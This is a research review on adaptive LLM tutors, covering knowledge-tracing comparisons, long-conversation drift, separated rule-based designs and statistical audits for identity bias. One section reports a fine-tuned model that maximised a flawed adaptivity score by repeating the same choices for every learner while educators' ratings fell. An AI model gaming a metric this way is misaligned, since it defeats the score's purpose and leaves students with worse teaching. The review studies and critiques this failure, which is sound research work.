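The next table shows the share of wrong predictions in each part of a student's record. "Steady" students switched between right and wrong answers at most once.

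| Students and part of record | DKT | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, early | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Steady, middle | 15% | 29% | 18% |
| Steady, late | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Others, early | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Others, middle | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Others, late | 27% | 38% | 34% |

A tutor's early errors are the most worrying for stereotyping, because a name or label can have the most influence when the tutor has seen only one or two answers. In the earlier example of two groups with different starting estimates, each right answer multiplied the odds of mastery by 4.5, so one right answer more than made up the difference. If a tutor read answers so poorly that each right one multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the student from the lower group would need four right answers to make up the difference. Hooshyar and colleagues gave the model no information about identity,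 so they did not test whether this happens.

The paper also emphasises the early errors, but the fine-tuned model fell furthest behind DKT late in the record. For steady students, the gap was 6 points early on and 13 points at the end. Poor use of a long record is a more lasting problem, since a tutor's wrong first impression of a student could then persist even after many good answers.

The fine-tuned model's mastery estimates were also unstable, moving by an average of 0.29 between attempts at the same skill, compared with 0.11 for DKT. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the estimate dropped to 50% after the second answer, then rose to 85% after the third.

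Hooshyar and colleagues also counted how often an estimate moved in the wrong direction, such as falling after a right answer. This happened in 50% of updates for the original model, 45% for the fine-tuned one and 41% for DKT. The original model did no better than chance, and DKT's rate was also high. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since even Bayesian knowledge tracing can raise an estimate after a wrong answer.

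The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage because the prompts contained each quiz's number and the name of the skill, but not the question itself, so the model could not use its ability to read. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched deep knowledge tracing on single predictions when given richer text. The team chose Llama 3 8B partly because of its results in Borchers and Shou's experiment, where it wrote the highest-rated replies but did not respond to the missing evidence.

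Even the early weakness might disappear if the model has the text of the question, because it can then estimate the question's difficulty before the student has answered anything. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models may have less trouble than other methods with new students. It also introduces a harder test: predicting what a particular student will answer, including systematic mistakes.

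### From an estimate to a lesson that works

An accurate estimate of what a learner knows helps the learner only if the tutor acts on it. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies and found that only nine estimated what the learner knew, acted on the estimate, had an explicit teaching strategy and also measured an outcome, such as performance on a later task. To be counted among the nine, a study did not have to show that the outcome changed the tutor's next estimate.

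Only ten of the 88 studies measured how much people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The counts are low partly because some studies, such as those of simulated students, weren't meant to measure human learning. Still, the studies provide little direct evidence that an LLM tutor teaches better because it has estimated a student's skill.

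Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools that combined an LLM tutor with a separate algorithm for choosing exercises. Students whose exercises adapted to their progress did better on a final exam, taken without AI, than students who got a fixed sequence.

### Drift in long conversations

A tutor may also start at the right level and then drift away from it. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) instructed four fairly small models to teach Spanish at beginner, intermediate or advanced level. Each model also played the student, in 360 nine-turn conversations.

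The tutors' Spanish generally became harder to read as the conversations went on, and the differences between the three levels shrank but did not disappear. On one readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, messages from the advanced-level tutors still averaged 12 to 17 points lower than those from the beginner-level tutors.

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that instructions alone are too brittle to keep a tutor at a stated level. Adak and colleagues cite this study as their evidence that tutors drift. However, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan told the simulated student that it was learning Spanish but not at what level, so the supposed beginners may have written fluent Spanish. A tutor that adapted to demonstrated skill would then start at the stated level and move towards the level of the student's messages, as these tutors did. Distinguishing drift from adaptation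 would require a simulated student that keeps writing like a beginner.

If a stated level can lose influence within nine turns, a stated identity might too. Single-prompt audits would then overestimate how much a label affects a long conversation.

A newer benchmark, EduClaw-Bench, simulates 30 days of tutoring with learners based on real students' answers. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, almost none of the tested combinations of model and software kept up strong tutoring for the whole period, even with GPT-5.5. This failure is broader than drifting from a level, because the tutor also had to remember the learner's progress and space out practice.

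### Results for models from 2026

The removal test and the comparison with DKT used models from 2024. Researchers have used different tests on newer models, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show where problems remain.

LongTutor, a benchmark from 2026, gives a model a student's learning history and tests whether it can find relevant facts, diagnose what the student currently knows, and teach accordingly. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on several models in *RegulaTutor*, with 1,000 cases and 199 records per student. Another language model scored the teaching.

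| Model | Facts found correctly | Correct diagnoses | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 37.7% | 3.56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4% | 45.5% | 3.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5% | 48.2% | 3.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 25.8% | 3.05 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.0% | 29.7% | 2.63 |

All the models were poor at diagnosis, and Qwen, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did better at it than Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 got the highest teaching score but diagnosed fewer than two in five cases correctly. Li and colleagues also tested the models inside a framework that retrieves evidence from the record and links it to teaching decisions. Within this framework, Gemini found 75.6% of the facts and the judge's score for its teaching rose to 3.92, but the share of cases it diagnosed correctly fell to 37.6%.

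Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEdu*, report much higher fact-finding scores on the same benchmark, with 84% for Claude Opus 5 and 78% for GPT-5.6. But their teaching score for GPT-5.6 was only 1.89, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Their best diagnosis score was 54%, from a model they had trained partly on LongTutor material, after removing any examples that overlapped with their tests.

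The basic problem remains in the 2026 models that researchers have tested. Some are good at finding facts in a student's record, but even the best diagnosed only slightly more than half of the cases correctly. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

### Recognising a student's needs without acting on them

Another experiment, *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026), separated how a model assesses a student from how it acts on that assessment. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro short descriptions of 2,000 invented learners. For each learner, the model planned five activities and chose options for each activity from a fixed menu, including one of four levels of support. The researchers scored each choice from −1 to +1 based on how well it suited such a learner according to educational theory.

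In a separate check on 200 descriptions, the model almost always recognised whether the learner was a novice, was already informed, or held a misconception. Its agreement with the correct labels was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But its choices of support scored 0.245 on average, barely above the 0.209 expected from random choices.

The scoring assumed that the learner knew equally little in all five activities, which may help explain why the model appears to disregard its own correct assessment of the learner. Good tutors usually give a novice a lot of support at first and then withdraw it. A plan that moved steadily from the most support to the least would use all four options and score about the same as random choice. When the researchers rescored the 30 worst plans assuming that the learner made progress, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.27.

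Thirty-one trained educators did not see the problem that the scores suggested. They rated the 30 worst-scoring plans 4.46 out of 5 on average, and the eight best-scoring plans 4.39. Their ratings are not strong evidence either, because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and did not agree on which plans were better.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-32B, to get higher scores. On the 30 worst cases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the educators' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The new plans repeated the same choices in all five activities. They also used stock descriptions, which may explain part of the fall. Although the overall score had gone up, the fine-tuned model no longer varied the type of task according to what learners already knew. When the researchers tried it on 200 new learners, it gave all of them repeated practice.

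One recommended method is to give the tutor pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the learner and score how its decision changes. This is close to Borchers and Shou's approach, but it measures a teaching decision instead of a distance between texts.

### Varying skill and identity together

The tests in this section changed the evidence of skill and left out identity, while most of the audits described earlier changed identity and kept the student's work the same. A tutor could pass both kinds of test and still treat some students unfairly. Suppose it gives level 3 exercises to weak students from groups A and B, level 8 exercises to strong students from group A, and level 5 exercises to strong students from group B. An identity audit that used only weak students would show no difference between the groups, and a skill test would show that stronger students get harder work in both groups.

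To detect the problem, researchers have to vary both things and compare how much the tutor responds to skill in each group:

$$\left[Y(\text{strong, A}) - Y(\text{weak, A})\right] - \left[Y(\text{strong, B}) - Y(\text{weak, B})\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the level of the exercises, and the result is (8 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 3. The result would be 0 if the tutor responded equally to skill in both groups.

A literature search found no experiment that varies both a student's skill and identity, though one may exist. EduFair-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a simulated student who always struggles, but it could be extended to vary both.

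Tan and colleagues' essay experiment comes closer in one respect, because its essays differed in quality. The feedback they collected could give a first answer to whether a label changes comments on strong essays more than on weak ones, although the two groups also differ in other ways, such as length. A cleaner experiment would use a stronger and a weaker version of the same essay, with the labels added to both.

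## Designs that tie adaptation to demonstrated skill

A language model that diagnoses students poorly can still be useful in a tutor if other software makes the diagnosis. In a separated design, ordinary code estimates what the student knows and chooses what to do next, and the language model only puts that choice into words. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes one such system. Adak and colleagues list several others that pick a teaching move before writing the reply.

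### How a separated tutor works

Each time the student responds, the program goes through four steps.

1. It collects evidence: whether the student's step was right, which skill the step used, and whether the student had a hint.
2. It updates the mastery estimate for that skill, for example with Bayesian knowledge tracing.
3. It applies written rules to choose a teaching move.
4. It asks the language model to word that move.

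Kadir's rules have an order of priority, so that a ban on hints overrides a proposal to give one. A student gets no hint before making an attempt, and moves on once the mastery estimate passes 0.95. A simplified set of rules for an algebra tutor might look like this:

| Situation | Teaching move |
|---|---|
| No attempt yet | Ask for a first step and give no hint |
| First mistake on this problem | Ask a question that exposes the mistake |
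| Second mistake on this problem | Show the step on a similar problem |
| Right step, estimate below 0.95 | Set another problem on the same skill |
| Right step, estimate of 0.95 or more | Go on to the next skill |

Suppose the tutor estimates a 0.60 probability that a student knows how to remove a constant from one side of an equation. It sets 3x + 5 = 20, and the student writes "3x = 25, u just move the 5 over". With the slip, guess and learning probabilities used earlier (0.1, 0.2 and 0.1), this mistake lowers the estimate to 0.24. Under the rule for a first mistake, the program sends the language model the equation, the step 3x = 25, and an instruction to ask what 3x + 5 would then equal without giving the correct step. The model might write, "If 3x is 25, what does 3x + 5 come to? Does that match the equation?"

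The student replies, "oh its 30. so 3x = 15, take 5 off both sides". The step is right, but because it followed a hint, it is weaker evidence than an unaided answer. A designer could allow for this by raising the guess probability to 0.4 for every answer that follows a hint. The estimate then rises to 0.48, instead of the 0.63 it would have reached after an unaided answer. Since 0.48 is below 0.95, the tutor sets another problem on the same skill, such as 2x − 7 = 9. The language model confirms the step and introduces the new equation.

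Raising the guess probability after a hint is fair, unlike raising it for one group of students, because it depends on what happened on that question. Two students with the same record get the same action from the tutor, whatever their names are. Anyone with the log can also redo the arithmetic and check that the rules led to that action.

### What the wording model is told

In the example, the wording model received the algebra from the student's sentence but not the sentence itself, and no name, school, profile or earlier conversation. Kadir's system sends more: the chosen moves, the skill, the mastery estimate, the number of attempts, the rules in force and "relevant dialogue history".

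The mastery estimate is unnecessary at this point because the rules have already used it. It may also do harm, since a low number could affect the wording much as the label "does not meet academic standards" did in Tan and colleagues' essay experiment.

The dialogue history is riskier, since students reveal a lot about themselves in how they write. In an article for Digital Promise, Carnegie Learning describes testing its tutor LiveHint AI with simulated students. When a message included "I am Spanish", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch languages. It was also more likely to add explanations and use simpler language when a message contained typos or slang. In a separated tutor, two students who did identical algebra would get the same teaching move, but the one who typed "u" instead of "you" might read a simpler version of it.

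Withholding the student's sentence prevents this, but it also discards useful evidence. For example, "Move the 5 over" suggests that the student has learned a trick with symbols without understanding why it works. A compromise is to have one model match the explanation to a fixed list of common misconceptions, and to send the wording model only the result. But the identity cue could still affect the matching. If the matching model misread a dialect, it would record a misconception that the student doesn't have, and the rules would act on it every time. I think this error is more dangerous than a patronising sentence, because the log would make the tutor's decision look objective.

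### Results with simulated students

Kadir compared the separated system with a single language model that made and worded every decision from one prompt. Both used GPT-4o mini. Kadir ran 2,400 simulations with artificial students, whose rates of learning, slipping and guessing came from ASSISTments records.

| | Single model | Separated system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in mastery | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Hints per conversation | 6.8 | 0.44 |
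| Average mastery gain per hint | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Followed the teaching rules | 62% | 100% |

The separated system produced a smaller gain but gave far fewer hints. Kadir argues that the single model's gain was inflated, because a student who has nearly been given the answer will get it right without learning much. This is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it without a test that students take unaided. The separated tutor may instead have given too little help.

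The 100% figure shows that the code worked, since code that blocks hints before an attempt can't break that rule. The 62% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the single model's prompt stated the rules.

Six educators compared 24 pairs of conversations and preferred the separated system in 92% of their judgements. They liked that it did not reward a student for repeatedly typing "idk". The single model sometimes did better on trivial sums such as 3 + 0 because the separated system gave unneeded help.

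This work does not test for stereotyping, because the artificial students differed in skill and behaviour but had no names, dialects or backgrounds. Readable rules also don't guarantee learning. Adak and colleagues describe a tutor that followed an editable script and held students' attention better than reading did, but produced no significant short-term learning advantage.

### Finding evidence in a conversation

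Code can check whether 3x = 25 follows from an equation, but students show much of their understanding in prose. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, tried to extend knowledge tracing to this evidence.

They first had GPT-4o read each conversation, mark each of the student's replies as right or wrong, and list the skills it required. The skills came from the Common Core, a set of American school standards. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the next reply would be right. For each skill, the model reads the conversation up to the tutor's latest question and scores the words "True" and "False" as answers to whether the student has the skill. If those scores are $v_T$ and $v_F$, the mastery estimate is

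$$z = \frac{e^{v_T}}{e^{v_T} + e^{v_F}},$$

and the predicted chance of a right reply is the average of $z$ over the skills that the question requires.

On 153 real conversations between students and Khanmigo, this method had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for both Bayesian and deep knowledge tracing. The older methods were unlikely to do well on this data, because its 623 marked replies were spread over 164 skills. But the new method's predictions were right only 58% of the time, the same as predicting that every reply is correct. It did better on a much larger set of conversations, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.64 for the Bayesian method, but GPT-3.5 played the students in that set.

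An example from Scarlatos and colleagues shows why a tutor should be careful with these estimates. A student had to find a point that divides a line segment in a given ratio, and the model estimated the student's mastery of this skill at 0.62. The student answered the tutor's opening question correctly, the tutor asked a harder one, and the estimate fell to 0.35. The lower estimate was a good prediction, because the student got the harder question wrong. But a mastery estimate shouldn't fall because the tutor has asked something difficult. A rule that responds to low estimates with easier work would penalise the student for the tutor's choice of question. A separated tutor therefore needs one estimate for the student's mastery and another for the question's difficulty.

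The marking is also a weak point, as GPT-4o's marks were right 76% of the time on the last reply of each Khanmigo conversation. GPT-4o also had access to the whole conversation, including later turns that a live tutor wouldn't have. Both the marking and the prediction use the student's own words, so dialect could affect the mastery estimate at either stage, but the experiment did not test for this.

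### A five-month trial in Taipei

The strongest evidence for choosing students' exercises separately from the chatbot comes from the high-school trial mentioned earlier. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that chose exercises in a Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and the same GPT-4o chatbot. The algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise for a random half of the students, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

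The algorithm estimates how much effort a student needs to solve a problem. Students rarely write working code on the first try, so marking first attempts right or wrong would reveal little. Instead, a language model counts the serious attempts and ignores resubmissions that only fix a typo or the spacing. Expected effort $E$ falls with practice according to

$$E_{t+1} = c + (E_t - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a_t)},$$

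where $c$ is the effort at which the student levels off, $\tau$ is learning speed, and $a_t$ is the difficulty of the exercise, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The algorithm keeps many possible combinations of these values. It gives more weight to those that fit the student's attempts so far, then simulates the next ten exercises to choose a difficulty.

Its target difficulty depends on how much of the possible improvement the student still has to make. Under its formulas, a student known to have the highest speed the model allows ($\tau = 0.5$) should get one easy exercise, one medium one, and then very hard ones. A student with the lowest speed ($\tau = 0.1$) should get five easy, two medium and two hard exercises before the very hard ones. The platform also required every student to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard exercises in each module, so a mistakenly low estimate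 can't keep anyone on easy work indefinitely.

The 770 students in the main analysis scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam, taken on paper without AI, if the algorithm had chosen their exercises. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with earlier Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). The beginners' gain is encouraging for students who start behind, but judging by the published p-values, a difference this large between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

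It is less clear that matching the exercises to skill caused the gain. Students in the adaptive group completed the same number of exercises, but their exercises were harder on average and they spent more time on them. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, but their evidence is a pilot analysis of 28 students, too few to settle the matter. A better study would include a third group that received equally hard exercises in an order unrelated to their skill.

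It is also unclear what the trial's algorithm assumed about new students. According to the main text, its starting estimate used a pre-course survey and performance on earlier modules. The survey asked about demographics, parents' education and Python experience, but the supplement's detailed list of inputs includes only behaviour on the platform. If parents' education did affect the first exercises, the system was partly using students' background, even though it later adapted to their work. The inputs also included a language model's rating of how productively each student used the chatbot, so a student's phrasing could count there too.

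### Where students start and how fast they learn

A tutor needs to know whether students differ mainly in what they already know or in how fast they learn. In 2023, Koedinger and colleagues reported an "astonishing regularity" in learning rates across 27 datasets from tutors, online courses and educational games. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, explain their model. In simplified form, the log odds that student $i$ answers correctly after $T$ earlier attempts at a skill are

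$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{start}_i + \text{rate}_i \times T.$$

A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. For learning rate, the figures at the same percentiles were about 8 and 7.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, confirmed it with a large sample at Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that college students with weaker maths preparation started lower in chemistry but learned it at nearly the same rate. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, used data from their own company's platform. They found that differences in starting knowledge amounted to about 12 attempts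 against 3, while differences in learning rate amounted to about 8 against 7.

The finding about speed is less secure than these replications suggest. Lee and colleagues refitted the original model using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Students usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to a hundred attempts is flatter than one fitted to ten, and comparing students with different numbers of attempts can hide real differences in speed.

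A rough calculation from their median figures suggests that slower learners would then need about 9 attempts to reach 80% and faster learners about 5, while students who start with less knowledge would need about 9 and those who start with more about 3. Starting knowledge still matters more, but learning speed matters too. The Taipei algorithm's target, by contrast, measures improvement as a fraction of the student's own starting gap, so the starting point cancels out and only speed affects the ideal sequence. A tutor that also measured where each student started might do better.

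A low score on a tutor's first tasks is therefore not a sign of a slow learner. The student may need more practice to reach the same goal, so the tutor should not lower the goal. Since starting knowledge varies so much, the tutor should use these tasks to measure it instead of guessing it from a group average.

A short diagnostic can do this. With the slip and guess probabilities from the algebra example, an estimate that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.95 after two right answers and drops below 0.02 after two wrong ones, before allowing for learning. Testing 15 skills this way would take 30 questions. If each skill requires the one before it, the tutor can test the middle skill first, then the middle of the later or earlier half, and so on, which takes only eight questions across four skills. Real skills are seldom so well ordered, and one slip can send the search the wrong way. The tutor should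 therefore continue to ask occasional questions above the student's estimated level, to give the student a chance to prove a low estimate wrong.

### Why training on an adaptivity score backfired

A developer could also train the language model to adapt instead of using rules. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried this in the October 2026 study described earlier. The adaptivity score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but educators' ratings fell.

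The main reason lies in how the score adds up. Each plan has five activities with five choices each. If $f_d(a)$ is the score that option $a$ earns for choice $d$ with a particular learner, the total is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} f_d(a_{t,d}).$$

Nothing in the formula connects one activity with the next, and $f_d$ stays the same throughout because the score is calculated as if the learner never improves. The highest-scoring plan therefore repeats the best option for each choice in all five activities. The trained model produced such a plan in every case the researchers tested, including 200 new ones, but had never done so before training.

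Educators complained about repetition in some of their ratings of the retrained plans. Those ratings averaged 2.2, and the rest averaged 3.2. Some of the overall fall in ratings probably came from the stock descriptions, which no longer mentioned the learner.

The total score also did not reflect the loss of adaptation in task type. On the 200 new learners, the task-type score fell from 0.24 to 0.04 while the total rose from 0.30 to 0.42. A tutor could therefore give everyone the same type of task, pass an identity audit and still improve its adaptivity score.

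The Taipei algorithm also adds up a separate score for each exercise, but its target difficulty rises as the student learns, so repeating one level is not the best strategy. Letting the learner improve does not fully solve the problem, though. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored their plans on that basis, the retrained model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the plans that the educators preferred still did not score higher. They recommend that anyone who publishes such a score also show an answer that scores perfectly, which here would have let a developer see the problem before training anything.

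### Simpler safeguards

Removing names and profiles from the prompt takes almost no effort and should come first. In the essay experiment, stated labels had larger effects than names, so removing both would eliminate most of the known problem. The tutor should still keep the record of the student's answers. Students can still reveal their background as they write, however, and Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to steer a model's internal inference about the user towards "no information".

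Telling the model to ignore a student's identity is a weaker measure. If the prompt contains an identity label, the developer can delete it instead. The instruction may help with cues in the student's own writing, but evidence on similar instructions gives reason for doubt. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan found that telling a model to teach at a certain level did not keep it there for nine turns. The instruction is worth trying, but only with a check on the tutor's output.

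Learner models that students can see and correct offer a different kind of protection, because a student may know that an entry is wrong when nobody else does. The separated design makes these models easier to build because its estimates and rules are already readable. Kadir's prototype, for instance, shows students why it has withheld a hint.

The tutor should handle corrections about skill differently from corrections about preferences. If a student says "I already know this", the tutor can set a hard question on the skill and use the answer to update its estimate of the student's ability. Raising the estimate on request would favour confident students, and lowering it on request would hurt modest ones. UPchieve found that language models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths. The tutor should accept a correction about the student's preferred language or interests at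 once, because the student is the authority on these.

### Needs, requests and labels

Language learners and disabled students remain the hardest cases for a tutor meant to adapt only to demonstrated skill. It helps to ask why the tutor is adapting.

| Reason for adapting | Student learning English | Student with dyslexia |
|---|---|---|
| Measured need | Solves equations but misreads word problems | Explains a step correctly aloud but leaves it out in writing |
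| Requested accommodation | Chooses explanations in Spanish | Asks to have problems read aloud |
| Assumption from a label | Gets easier algebra because a profile says "English learner" | Gets shorter explanations because a profile says "learning disability" |

A tutor can treat a measured need like any other evidence of skill, provided it measures the right skill. Suppose it estimates a student's skill at 0.8 for algebra and 0.4 for reading English, and the student gets a word problem wrong. If the tutor treats the problem as pure algebra, with the same slip and guess probabilities as before, its algebra estimate falls to 0.33. If it counts reading as a second required skill, as Stinar and colleagues suggested, the algebra estimate falls only to 0.72 and the reading estimate falls to 0.17. The sensible next step is to set the same mathematics in plainer words or in symbols. If the student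 gets it right, the difficulty was with reading, and the tutor can keep using plainer words until the student's reading improves. A tutor can also give clearer wording to all students, as in the MATHia trial with emerging readers.

A student who asks to have problems read aloud shouldn't have to fail a few first, and neither should a student whose school has already agreed to an accommodation such as extra time. These supports change how the student receives a problem or gives an answer, and the mathematics should stay as demanding as before. The platform can store them as settings ("read aloud: on", "timer: off") and apply them in code, so that the language model never receives the word "dyslexia".

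Such settings sometimes have to change the learner model as well. The speed-sensitive version of Bayesian knowledge tracing that Day tested treats a mistake after a long pause as stronger evidence that the student lacks the skill. A student who uses a screen reader is slow on almost every question. With a slip probability of 0.15 and a guess probability of 0.2, a slow mistake would lower the estimated probability that the student has the skill from 0.5 to 0.09, compared with 0.16 in the ordinary model. The tutor should ignore speed for this student, because time spent listening is not evidence about maths skill.

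A label alone gives the tutor none of this information. "English learner", for example, covers students who can barely follow a sentence and students who are nearly fluent. Some students who need support won't ask for it, whether from embarrassment or because they don't know it exists. This is the best argument for using labels anyway, but the tutor can meet that need by offering everyone the same choices at the start and letting teachers switch them on.

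Carnegie Learning reached a similar view about language after testing LiveHint AI. In the Digital Promise article, the company suggests letting students choose another language instead of having the tutor switch automatically. A student who writes "I am Spanish" may be practising English, and can say so if the tutor asks.

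## How to audit a tutor for both skill and identity

An auditor needs to check that a tutor's teaching changes when the student's record of skill changes, and stays the same when only the student's identity changes. The same tutor should pass both checks, because one that gave every student the same hint would pass a bias test but teach badly.

One experiment can provide both results if the auditor varies skill and identity together, in every combination, on the same problems.

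### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. An auditor writes 250 algebra situations in which a student has just made a mistake, such as turning 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25. Each situation has four versions, which combine one of two student records with one of two names. The record shows that the student got either nine or three of the last ten similar equations right. The name is common among either White Americans or Hispanic Americans. The equation, the mistake and the student's message are the same in all four versions.

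The tutor replies to all 1,000 versions. A scorer who can't see the record or the name then notes whether each reply leaves the correction to the student ("Check your second line") or shows how to make it. A student who usually gets these equations right has probably just slipped, so a good tutor should leave the correction to that student more often.

| Replies that leave the correction to the student | White-associated names | Hispanic-associated names |
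|---|---|---|
| Strong record | 80% | 68% |
| Weak record | 30% | 30% |

The skill effect is the gap between strong and weak records, averaged over the two sets of names:

$$\frac{(80-30)+(68-30)}{2} = 44 \text{ points}$$

The identity effect is the gap between the two sets of names when the record stays the same. It is 80 − 68 = 12 points for strong students and 30 − 30 = 0 points for weak ones.

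So this tutor adapts to skill, but it gives strong students with Hispanic-associated names fewer chances to find their own mistakes. With a White-associated name, a strong record adds 50 points compared with a weak one. Strong students with Hispanic-associated names lose 12 of those points, about a quarter of the benefit.

A third record would make the skill result more convincing, because a tutor might respond to a general impression that someone is a good student rather than to the skill the problem needs. The auditor can add a student who got nine out of ten fractions questions right but only three out of ten equations. The tutor should treat this student's mistake in an equation much as it treats the weak student's. If the skill effect is small, Borchers and Shou's removal test can help show which parts of the record the tutor ignores.

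The tutor should receive the record as it would in normal use. For many products, this means opening a new test account for each version, giving the account that version's name, and answering ten earlier questions before making the mistake. Reusing an account could let the tutor's memory of one version affect its reply to the next. Outside researchers can run this test without the company's help, if the terms of use allow it.

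### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal treatment

Audits often find no statistically significant differences between groups. This may mean that the tutor treats the groups alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference.

Suppose each reply in the example scores 1 if it leaves the correction to the student and 0 if it doesn't. When only the name in a situation changes, the scores of the two replies differ by −1, 0 or 1. If they differ in about a quarter of pairs, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 25 situations instead of 250, the auditor would have only a 22% chance of finding the 12-point gap significant, and would otherwise report "no significant difference" for a tutor that stereotypes.

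To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1, or 10 points, the auditor needs about 196 pairs:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 196$$

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

To show that a tutor treats two groups alike, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference between the groups that would be too small to matter. The tutor passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A tutor whose true difference is as large as the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

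If the margin is 0.1 and the tutor really does treat both groups alike, an 80% chance of passing takes about 215 pairs:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.28)\times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 214$$

The figure 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the interval has to fall between the two ends of the margin. The worked example, with 250 pairs for each type of record, would give the following results.

| Students compared | Difference between names | 90% interval | Within 10 points? |
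|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record | 12 points | 6.8 to 17.2 | No |
| Weak record | 0 points | −5.2 to 5.2 | Yes |
| Average of both | 6 points | 2.3 to 9.7 | Yes |

The average passes even though the tutor fails with strong students, so the auditor should require a pass for each type of record. The last row also shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. (Its interval assumes that the gaps for strong and weak students on the same problem are unrelated.)

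A small audit can find "no significant difference" by luck, but it can't pass an equivalence test that way. With 25 pairs, the confidence interval would extend about 16 points either side of the estimate, so it could never fit inside a 10-point margin. An equivalence test therefore gives companies a reason to run larger audits.

The auditor has to choose the margin by judgement, because no trial has shown how large a difference must be before students learn less. A 10-point margin is a fifth of the skill effect in the example, the 50-point gap between strong and weak students. Many parents would consider that too much, but a 5-point margin would require about 860 pairs. The auditor also needs more pairs if the tutor has a small real difference. With a 10-point margin and a true gap of 3 points, the audit would need about 315 pairs instead of 215.

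### What to decide before the test

An auditor should publish a plan before seeing the results, because choices made afterwards can make almost any tutor look fair or unfair.

The plan should list the identity cues and explain how the tutor will receive them. If the product sends the tutor a first name and a school profile, the audit should vary both, using many names for each group. Swapping two names from the same group, such as Emily and Claire, also helps. If that changes the replies as much as swapping Emily for Juan, the tutor may be reacting to any change in the prompt rather than to ethnicity.

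The auditor should state how each teaching behaviour ought to change with skill. Hints and exercise difficulty should change, but mathematical correctness and respectful tone should stay the same, so the auditor should test those two for equivalence between strong and weak students too. In the example, the auditor would also have to set a minimum skill effect, perhaps 20 points, because even a 2-point effect could be statistically significant in a large enough audit.

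The results should keep their plus and minus signs, unlike the averages in EduFair-Bench, with a clear statement of which group each sign favours.

Careless scoring makes a tutor look fairer than it is. If a scorer misjudged one reply in ten at random, the 12-point gap would shrink to about 9.6 points. Zhao and colleagues checked their AI judge against three people, who did not know which tutor or which student identity they were scoring. An auditor can take the same precaution with the AI judge by replacing every name in the replies with a neutral placeholder. The auditor should also give the judge some replies that are identical except for the names, because a judge that scores them differently is itself biased.

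Running many tests causes two separate problems. An auditor who searches for differences will find some by chance. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05.$$

The auditor then reports only the $k$ smallest p-values as significant. In the audit by Dang and colleagues, this excluded one gender gap with a p-value of 0.025, which would have counted as significant if it had been the only test.

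A perfectly fair tutor can fail an audit that requires it to pass every equivalence test. Three behaviours, two pairs of groups and two types of record make 12 tests. If the tutor has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 7% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 12 to 80% would take about 400 pairs per test instead of 215.

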